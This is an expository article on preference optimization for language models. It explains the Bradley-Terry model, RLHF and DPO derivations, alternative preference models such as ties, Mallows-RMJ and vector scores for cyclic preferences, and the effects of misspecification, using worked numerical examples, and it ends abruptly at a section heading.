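# Preference optimization for language models without a parametric model of human preference

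## How comparisons between responses become a training signal

Preference optimization is the stage of language-model training that uses judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, and then train it on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

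*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of comparisons as a training signal to 2011, before today's language models. That year, two groups independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from qualitative comparisons between behaviors instead of from a numerical reward written by an engineer. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later. Most of these methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns hidden quality scores into choice probabilities. A growing group of methods does without the formula, and understanding them requires knowing where it is used in the standard procedure.

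A language model is a policy π(y|x), a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

### Preference data

Each data point consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y', and a label for which response the annotator chose. For example, the prompt might ask for a summary of a forum post. The model writes two summaries, and the annotator picks one.

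For InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 strongly correlated pairs from one prompt. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

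Since annotators disagree, the label behaves like a random draw and can be described by the preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x), the chance that a randomly drawn annotator picks y over y'. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define it as the conditional probability of the label given the prompt and the two responses, with no mention of quality. Its only constraint is that P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) sum to 1. The agreement rate roughly indicates its size. If every pair had the same preference probability p, two independent annotators would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 72.6% would correspond to p of about 0.84.

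### Rewards, link functions and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward r(x, y) is a single number that is supposed to measure how good response y is. Nobody observes it. The common assumption, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) sets out, is that an unobservable true reward lies behind the choices. The link function Φ turns a difference in reward into a preference probability:

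P(y ≻ y' | x) = Φ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') )

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives the standard economic reading. Each response has a common average reward, an individual's valuation adds a random shock to it, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. Φ is then the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two shocks. If that difference follows a normal distribution, the link is the probit curve. If it follows a logistic distribution, the link is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

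P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ) = exp(r(x, y)) / ( exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y')) )

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a person chooses the response with the higher reward. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. For example, odds of 0.73 to 0.27 are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. With a standard probit link, the same gap of 1 would give 0.84, so a reward gap corresponds to a particular choice probability only once the link is fixed.

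The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice probability. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the fitted rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

### Two-stage RLHF

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model. The network is usually the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Writing y_w for the response the annotator chose and y_l for the one the annotator rejected, training minimizes the logistic loss

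L(r) = −E log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where E denotes the average over the data. When the reward model places the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss on that pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. When it places the rejected response ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. If 73 of 100 annotators choose y and 27 choose y', the average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1, the point at which the predicted probability matches the observed share. This loss is the Bradley-Terry model in the form of a training objective.

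The second stage trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

maximize over π:  E r(x, y) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),  with y drawn from π

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Developers usually optimize this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization). *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes this process as demanding, because the model must generate fresh responses throughout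 training and the results are sensitive to settings such as β and the learning rate.

The objective nevertheless has an exact solution on paper. Take one prompt and define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The division by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1, so π_r is a legitimate policy. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this expression for r into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

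β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x) )

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_r ∝ π_ref exp(r/β).

Suppose that the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and that their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy then favors the higher-reward one at odds of exp(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1, the same as among the annotators. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, they are about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces the response that 27% of annotators prefer. The objective rewards a high average score and has no term for reproducing the split among annotators.

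This derivation does not use the Bradley-Terry model, and it holds for any reward from any source. It does require a policy class that can represent every distribution. Gopalan and colleagues call such a class tabular, and a neural network with finitely many parameters does not meet this requirement.

### From the closed form to direct preference optimization

The closed form is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the sum by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

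Line 1, the closed form:
π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Line 2, the same equation solved for the reward:
r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Line 3, the difference between two responses to the same prompt, in which Z(x) cancels:
r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π_r(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x) )

Line 4, the preference probability:
P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π_r(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x) ) )

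Line 5, the average negative log-likelihood of the observed labels, with the trainable policy π in place of π_r:
L_DPO(π) = −E log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The logistic link first appears in line 4. Rafailov and colleagues substitute line 2 directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, which cancels Z(x) and introduces σ in one step. Separating the two shows that the cancellation requires only a model that depends on reward differences, so Z(x) would still cancel if line 4 used any other link.

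The policy's implicit reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). In the example with β = 0.1, the policy's odds for the better response are e^10 to 1, while the reference policy's are even. The implicit rewards of the two responses therefore differ by 0.1 × 10 = 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the value the example started with.

Each training step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so, as Wills and colleagues note, the chosen response can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger proportion. The size of the step depends on how inaccurately the implicit reward currently ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

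DPO replaces a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop with one supervised loss. It still relies on an assumption about the link between rewards and preferences, and this assumption directly affects the policy because the same network serves as both policy and reward model.

### Where the labels and the responses come from

DPO needs paired labels, each recording an annotator's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Unpaired labels apply to single responses, as when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing an alternative. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that unpaired labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Their method learns from these labels using a utility function borrowed from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. They also convert paired data by splitting each pair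 into two examples, marking the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. This loses information, since a mediocre response counts as desirable if the other one was worse.

Training methods also differ in which model generates the responses. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons. In the original DPO recipe, the reference policy generates the pairs and annotators label them once. When a public dataset contained responses from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fit a reference policy to the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between that policy and the model that generated the data. Online training samples new responses from the policy as it changes, and a reward model or an annotator evaluates them. PPO works this way. OpenAI also collected some new human comparisons of outputs from its PPO-trained models, although most of its comparison data came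 from its earlier supervised models.

Offline data can leave a policy unconstrained on responses that appear in no comparison. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a three-response example for IPO, a relative of DPO. If the data compare only y₁ with y₂, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not constrain the probability of y₃. A policy can then minimize the loss and still move a large share of its probability to y₃, with no bound on its KL divergence from the reference policy.

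Many experiments on preference training use UltraFeedback, a dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). It has 63,967 instructions with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Pairs built from averaged scores always fit a single ranking of the four responses, so the dataset does little to test methods designed for preferences that fit no single ranking.

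The usual benchmark is AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the evaluated model's answer. This judge favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detail instead of brevity. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression with terms for model, length difference and instruction difficulty, then compute the win rate with the length term set to zero. The correction narrows that range to 41.9–51.6% and raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

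### Levels of assumption

Preference-training methods differ in how much of this machinery they keep. An example with three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, is enough to show most of these differences. In this example, 73% of annotators prefer A to B, and 73% prefer B to C.

RLHF and DPO both make the strongest assumption, that preferences depend on a reward through a known link function. Suppose the reward for A is 1 higher than for B, and the reward for B is 1 higher than for C. The reward for A is then 2 higher than for C, so under the logistic link 88% of annotators must prefer A to C. Any other share contradicts the model. Wills and colleagues show that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly when the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to zero for every triple of responses, as they do here (1 + 1 − 2 = 0). A larger network cannot fit preferences that violate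 this condition, because the differences in any score sum to zero around a triple.

A reward with an unknown link can fit preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward cannot. Suppose that only 73% prefer A to C. The annotators still order the three responses consistently, but no Bradley-Terry reward fits because the log-odds do not add up (1 + 1 − 1 is not zero). These preferences do fit a link that reaches 0.73 at a reward gap of 1, stays flat up to a gap of 2 and then rises toward 1. Under this link, annotators pick the worse response 27% of the time at a gap of 1 and just as often at a gap of 2. Kallus requires only that the link be a cumulative distribution function, which can never decrease, and lets the data determine its shape. Because the link is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be identified, so a limit on the KL divergence has to determine how far the policy moves.

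Now suppose 73% prefer C to A. The majorities then run in a circle, and no reward with any link can represent them, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. A method that doesn't assume a reward can state its goal in terms of the table of preference probabilities. One such goal is to maximize the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y' | x)) minus a KL penalty, where Ψ is a function that the developer chooses and y' comes from a stated opponent. Azar and colleagues proposed this goal, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) restates it. The choice of opponent matters here because each response in the circle wins against one rival and loses to the other.

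The last level, which has only "preferred" and "not preferred" labels on single responses, is more a different kind of data with a different target than a weaker version of the other three. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, target the distribution that the preferred responses come from, without a model of how people compare responses. They do assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the preferred and not-preferred distributions, with the same mixing share for every prompt. If the two equally likely responses in the earlier example are labeled this way, the better response makes up 73% of the preferred examples and the target policy gives it a probability of 0.73, whereas RLHF with β = 0.1 would give it 0.99995.

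## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about people's choices

The Bradley-Terry model makes six assumptions about how annotators choose between responses. Each response has a single numerical reward. A logistic curve turns the difference between two rewards into a choice probability. That curve is the same for every prompt. Annotators share one set of rewards and differ only by random noise. Their preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The choice between two responses does not depend on which other responses are available. Data can contradict one of these assumptions but fit the rest, and the alternatives to Bradley-Terry drop different ones.

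### One reward, one curve, every prompt

Even if every annotator is consistent and has a reward that explains their own choices, majority preferences can form a cycle that no single reward can explain. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

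The logistic curve can be wrong even when annotators share a reward function. Suppose they click at random on 10% of comparisons and otherwise follow a Bradley-Terry model. The probability that they prefer a response with reward r to one with reward r' is then 0.05 + 0.9 σ(r − r'), which never rises above 0.95. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, and B's is 3 higher than C's, annotators choose A over B 91% of the time, and B over C equally often. A Bradley-Terry model that fits those two pairs predicts that they choose A over C 99% of the time, but the true share is 95%. The random clicks don't change the ordering of the responses, so preferences remain transitive.

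The Bradley-Terry model uses one logistic curve for every prompt, although people presumably agree more about arithmetic than about poems. It can still fit differences in steepness because the reward depends on the prompt. Doubling the rewards on arithmetic prompts gives the same probabilities as making the curve twice as steep on those prompts. The reward gap therefore reflects how strongly annotators agree, not necessarily how much better one response is. A gap of 3 means that 95% of annotators prefer the same response, and they may agree that strongly even when the responses differ only by a misplaced comma. Differences in the shape of the curve are harder to accommodate. If annotators sometimes click at random on medical questions but never on arithmetic, no rescaling makes one logistic curve fit both.

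### Annotators with different priorities

If annotators differ only by random noise, one person who judged the same pair many times would split their choices in the same proportions as the whole group. This fails whenever people want different things. Suppose half the annotators care only about accuracy and half only about tone, and each half follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward gap of 3 between responses that differ in the quality it cares about. Response A is accurate and polite, B is polite but wrong, and C is wrong and rude.

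Between A and B, the accuracy half chooses A 95% of the time and the tone half splits evenly, so A gets 73% of all choices. B likewise gets 73% against C. Both halves choose A over C 95% of the time, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two figures predicts 88%. Pooling two Bradley-Terry populations therefore does not always give a Bradley-Terry population. The pooled preferences in this example are still transitive, and a reward with a different link function would fit them.

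### The other responses on offer

The pairwise formula contains no third response, so the claim that other options have no effect comes into play when annotators see several responses at once. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to a set S of responses is the multinomial logit model, which Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, use as one of their two main examples:

P(y | S; x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ_{y' in S} exp(r(x, y'))

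The ratio between the probabilities of two responses is exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), whatever else S contains. This rule fails when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose annotators split evenly between a terse answer and a detailed one, and a developer adds a second detailed answer that differs from the first by a few words. The formula now gives each answer a third of the choices. But the annotators who prefer terse answers still do, so the terse answer should keep about half. A Bradley-Terry model can still fit every pairwise probability in this example.

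For InstructGPT, OpenAI converted rankings of up to nine responses into pairs, which assumes that an annotator's preference between two responses doesn't depend on the others shown. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that people's choices between lotteries systematically violated this kind of independence, shifting with the set of options.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

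Because choices vary, researchers usually define transitivity on probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that majorities line up:

if P(A ≻ B) ≥ ½ and P(B ≻ C) ≥ ½, then P(A ≻ C) ≥ ½

Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that the majority for the outer pair be at least as large as the other two:

if P(A ≻ B) ≥ ½ and P(B ≻ C) ≥ ½, then P(A ≻ C) ≥ max( P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) )

Any model with one reward per response and a single increasing link function satisfies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps. Neither of those is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either one. Bradley-Terry also fixes the exact share of people who prefer A to C, given the other two shares. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, weak stochastic transitivity requires that at least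 50% prefer A to C, strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 73%, and Bradley-Terry requires 88%.

The three groups of annotators with rotated rankings violate the weak condition. When some responses are similar, the strong condition can fail even though the weak one holds. Suppose A and B are the same essay, except that A corrects a spelling mistake, and C is a poem on the same subject. Perhaps 99% of annotators prefer A to B, and half prefer B to C. The strong condition then requires at least 99% to prefer A to C. But correcting one word will change few annotators' choice between the essay and the poem, so the true share may be 51%. This can happen even if every annotator's preferences are transitive. The model fails here because it assumes that a given reward gap produces the same preference probability however similar the two responses are.

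### Experiments on intransitive choice

The classic evidence that individuals can have intransitive preferences comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which reported consistent and predictable violations of transitivity under specified experimental conditions. Participants chose repeatedly, within a fairly short period, between specially constructed gambles, and Tversky tested their choice shares against weak stochastic transitivity. A person can produce such violations by ignoring small differences on one attribute. Suppose someone takes the gamble with the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than 10 percentage points, in which case they take the one with the better chance. They would prefer a 30% chance of $50 to a 37% chance of $45, and a 37% chance of $45 to a 44% chance of $40, but they would prefer the 44% chance of $40 to the 30% chance of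 $50. An annotator who overlooks small differences in accuracy and favors the better-written response would behave the same way.

Later researchers disputed Tversky's analysis more than his data. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write that his statistics did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered his data along with data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. They argue that violating weak stochastic transitivity does not imply intransitive preferences, because a mixture of transitive preferences can also violate it, as the rotated rankings do. A single person whose ranking changes from one choice to the next can produce the same violation.

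A condition known as the triangle inequality allows for such mixtures:

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons in a circle, so the three proportions add up to at most 2 for any mix of rankings. The three groups reach exactly 2. A circle in which each majority is 73% adds up to 2.19, so no mixture of consistent annotators can produce it. Tversky's data reportedly satisfy the inequality, which makes them weaker evidence of intransitive individuals than they first appeared. Mistakes can also push the sum above 2 when nobody is intransitive. If everyone ranks the responses A, B, C and makes mistakes only when comparing A with C, in 10% of those comparisons, the sum is 2.1.

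Butler and Pogrebna tested for intransitivity in a different way, using lotteries based on a paradox in probability in which each of three lotteries is likely to pay more than the next, in a circle. For example, three lotteries with equally likely prizes of (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7) each have an average prize of 5. The first has a 5/9 probability of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose intransitively. With 100 participants and 11 triples of lotteries, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Even under a model that allows preferences to differ between participants and error rates to differ between choice problems, at least three of the triples show convincing evidence of intransitivity.

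So some people have intransitive preferences among some options. But the experimenters designed those options to produce cycles, so the results don't measure how often cycles arise among ordinary responses to a prompt.

### What preference data can test

In *A diagnostic framework for the Bradley–Terry model*, Wu, Niezink and Junker (2022) developed ways to check the model against data. Their diagnostics cover both the objects being compared and the people who compare them, and they illustrated them on two survey datasets. The basic idea is to compare fitted with observed shares. For example, if 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer A to C, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts 66%, 66% and 80%. Each prediction is off by about seven points, and 100 judgments per pair would make chance an unlikely explanation. Checking the annotators also requires a record of who gave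 each label.

Language-model data seldom have this structure, though they contain plenty of disagreement and near-ties. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is one sign of this, although an agreement rate alone cannot separate random noise from lasting differences between people. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rates the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant responses, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites ten reward models trained by Wang and colleagues. The models' average reward gap between the chosen and rejected response is between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the data. Under a logistic link, those gaps correspond to probabilities of 35% to 95% for the recorded choice. This evidence is indirect because the ten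 models already assume Bradley-Terry.

There is even less evidence about cycles in people's preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cyclic test set on which a Bradley-Terry reward model does no better than random guessing, while the paper's own model is nearly perfect. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data, constructed from UltraFeedback, that mix transitive and cyclic preferences. These tests show that a model can represent cycles when the data contain them. Both papers cite older work, including Tversky's, for the claim that people's preferences are cyclic.

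The origin of the labels often settles whether a dataset could contain a cycle at all.

| Data | Source of the labels | Can the labels form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | Contractors rank four to nine responses together | Only across annotators, since each ranking is transitive |
| HH-RLHF | People choose one of two responses, with no option to call a tie | Not within a record, which holds only two responses |
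| Reddit TL;DR summaries | People choose between summaries and state their confidence | Only if people judge all three pairs among three summaries |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores each response | No, if the pairs come from averaged scores |
| Tang and Feng's rankings | A reward model scores each response | No |
| Huang and colleagues' synthetic data | The researchers construct preferences from UltraFeedback | Yes, by design |

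Labels derived from scores cannot form a cycle, even if people's choices would. An AI judge that reads both responses together can produce cycles, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the order of the responses also affects its labels. A cycle in those labels may therefore come from the judge rather than from people's preferences.

A proper test would take three responses to one prompt and collect many separate judgments of each pair. A single label per pair isn't enough, because annotators who choose at random produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Separating a 73% majority from an even split by two standard errors requires about 20 judgments of a pair. A 55% majority requires about 400 judgments per pair, or 1,200 for all three pairs.

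### Other fixed formulas

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the logistic curve. The oldest is the probit curve of the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The two often fit data about equally well, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). If both curves give a 73% chance of choosing A over B and B over C, the logistic curve predicts 88% for A over C and the probit curve predicts 89%. Their predictions differ substantially only when the gap between the two responses' scores is large. At six times the gap between A and B, the logistic curve predicts that about 1 annotator in 400 will choose the worse response, while the probit curve predicts 1 in 9,000. Few datasets have enough judgments of such lopsided pairs to show which curve is right. Switching to the probit curve also doesn't change the other five claims.

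Models with ties address a different weakness. Liu and colleagues use a formula that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / ( exp(r(x, y)) + θ exp(r(x, y')) )

The parameter θ is at least 1, and the probability of a tie is 1 minus the two responses' probabilities of winning. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is Bradley-Terry. With θ = 2 and a reward gap of 1, 58% of annotators prefer the better response, 27% call a tie and the rest prefer the worse one. If the labeling form has no tie option and annotators settle ties by coin flip, 71% of labels favor the better response. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels estimates the gap as 0.90 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues prove that ignoring ties always shrinks the estimated gap, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)).

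Liu and colleagues' correction assumes the coin flips, a single value of θ and a logistic form, so it replaces one set of assumptions with another. In their experiments, fine-tuning with the tie model outperformed fine-tuning with Bradley-Terry, but open-source language models supplied the tie labels. They give the scarcity of human-labeled data with ties as their main limitation.

The Mallows-RMJ model departs further from Bradley-Terry. It assumes that each prompt has one central ranking of responses and a dispersion φ(x) between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning noisier choices. Writing d(y, S) for the number of responses in the set S that rank above y, and |S| for the size of the set, the probability of choosing y is

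P(y | S; x) = φ(x)^d(y,S) / ( 1 + φ(x) + … + φ(x)^(|S|−1) )

When annotators compare two responses, the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + φ(x)), however much better it is. With φ(x) = 0.37, the better response wins 73% of the time in every pair, and no Bradley-Terry reward can fit that pattern. The formula also lets the odds between two responses depend on which others are shown. Annotators choose A over C at odds of 2.7 to 1 when they see only those two, and at 7.3 to 1 when they also see B.

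The model assumes that people are as likely to choose a nonsensical answer over an excellent one as to choose the lower of two adjacent answers in the ranking. Its central ranking makes cyclic preferences impossible. Tang and Feng explicitly state the underlying assumption that choice probabilities depend on the prompt and the options only through one reward per response.

To train a policy with this model, Tang and Feng rank the responses by their DPO implicit reward. Let u be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(u), whereas the pairwise Mallows-RMJ loss is −log φ(x) · σ(−u), with a sigmoid as a smooth replacement for a step function. When the policy favors the rejected response by a margin of 5, the slope of the DPO loss is 0.99 in magnitude, close to its maximum, while the slope of σ(−u) is only 0.007. A label that strongly contradicts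 the policy therefore has almost no influence on Mallows-RMJ training, which limits the harm from mistaken labels but also makes it harder to correct the policy when the label is right.

Tang and Feng's 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR compares these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. With pairwise data, the raw AlpacaEval win rate was 48.7% for Mallows-RMJ and 40.2% for DPO. After correction for length, DPO scored higher, at 41.2% to 39.3%, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, Mallows-RMJ scored 36.5% and DPO 32.6%.

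Training on the top two of five responses raised Mallows-RMJ's raw score to 53.0%, its length-controlled score to 42.0% and its Arena-Hard score to 37.2%. SimPO, a relative of DPO that also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, still had the best length-controlled score at 44.2%. Results were also mixed on the other base models. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO scored 58.0% after length correction, against 55.6% for the top-two version of Mallows-RMJ, but on Mistral-7B it scored 23.3% against 29.6%.

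The reward model ranks responses by score, so the labels contain no cycles and no disagreement between annotators. The results are therefore evidence about a loss function more than about people, and they cannot show whether Mallows-RMJ describes human choice better than Bradley-Terry does.

A model that allows preference cycles needs more than one number per response. Zhang and colleagues assign each response a vector and compute the log-odds of a preference from a pair of vectors, so that swapping the responses flips the sign. In two dimensions, the log-odds equal the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three vectors of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, because the angle from each vector to the next is the same, and so are the log-odds. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which one coordinate is the reward and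 the other is a constant.

With enough dimensions, the vectors can fit any table of preference probabilities, but a developer has to fix the number of dimensions in advance. Huang and colleagues show that in two dimensions, no response can beat every member of a cycle, even if annotators would all prefer it. This is because a response beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within a half-circle. Adding dimensions solves the problem for some cycles, but for any fixed number of dimensions, the problem remains for some cycle. Huang and colleagues add an ordinary scalar reward to the vector score, which lets one response beat every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, they report an improvement of 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it as the base model. This gain is modest compared with the gap between near-perfect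 accuracy and guessing that Zhang and colleagues found on data built to be cyclic.

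## How a wrong preference model changes the trained policy

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons produces rewards even when people don't choose the way the model assumes. White (1982) showed that, as the data grow, a maximum-likelihood estimate under a misspecified model approaches the member of the assumed family with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what this means for pairwise comparisons in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

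### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Up to a scaling factor, the average Bradley-Terry loss splits into two parts:

L(r) = constant + Σ w(x, y, y') · KL( P(y ≻ y' | x) ‖ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ) )

The sum runs over pairs of responses, and w is the share of the data that compares a given pair. Each KL divergence is between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the true preference probability and one with the predicted probability. The constant comes from the randomness of the labels, which no reward can remove.

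If the Bradley-Terry model holds, some reward makes the sum zero, and the fit recovers the true probability for every pair in the data. If the model fails, no reward makes the sum zero, and the weights w determine how the errors are distributed across pairs. More data of the same kind makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change the weights, so the errors stay the same.

The weights can determine which response ranks first. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts an even split for every pair. If they compare A with C only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first and C last and predicts that 81% prefer A to C, when only 27% do. If A and B were the rare pair instead, the best fit would rank B first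 and A last.

The way a developer collects data can also make the Bradley-Terry model fit perfectly, regardless of what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The reward is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). For example, a developer might take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one. The fitted reward would then measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, and the good fit would not be evidence of how people choose.

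DPO minimizes the same loss with the implicit reward in place of r. A policy that can express any distribution therefore converges to the same closest Bradley-Terry model. A real network can't express every distribution, which adds a separate error.

### The right order with the wrong spacing

Suppose annotators share a reward but the link function isn't logistic. Let the true link be

Φ(u) = 0.5 σ(4(u − 1.5)) + 0.5 σ(4(u + 1.5))

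where u is the difference in reward. Kallus uses this link in simulations. It could describe annotators who give a bonus worth 1.5 units of reward to whichever response they read first, when the order is random. For small differences in quality, the reading order almost always decides the label, so the curve is nearly flat around zero. It rises steeply near a gap of 1.5, where the difference in quality begins to outweigh the bonus.

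In an example with two prompts, each prompt has two responses that the reference policy produces equally often. The true reward gap between the responses is 1 for the first prompt and 2 for the second.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gap | 1 | 2 |
| Annotators who choose the better response | 56% | 94% |
| Reward gap in the Bradley-Terry fit | 0.24 | 2.76 |
| Optimal policy's probability of the better response, β = 1 | 73% | 88% |
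| The same probability with the fitted reward, β = 1 | 56% | 94% |
| With the fitted reward, β = 0.24 | 73% | 99.999% |
| With the fitted reward, β = 1.38 | 54% | 88% |

The policy trained on the fitted reward moves too little on the first prompt and too far on the second. The second reward gap should be twice the first, but in the fit it is 11.5 times the first. Changing β can't correct both errors, because it divides both gaps by the same number.

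The loss in average reward is smaller than one might expect from these probabilities. At β = 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.44, summed over the two prompts. When β is adjusted to give the same total divergence, the policy trained on the fitted reward chooses the better response 56% of the time on one prompt and 93% on the other. Its expected reward, also summed over the prompts, is 0.91 above the reference policy's, compared with 0.99 for the optimal policy. The wrong link therefore loses about 8% of the possible gain in this example.

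### When the right order is enough

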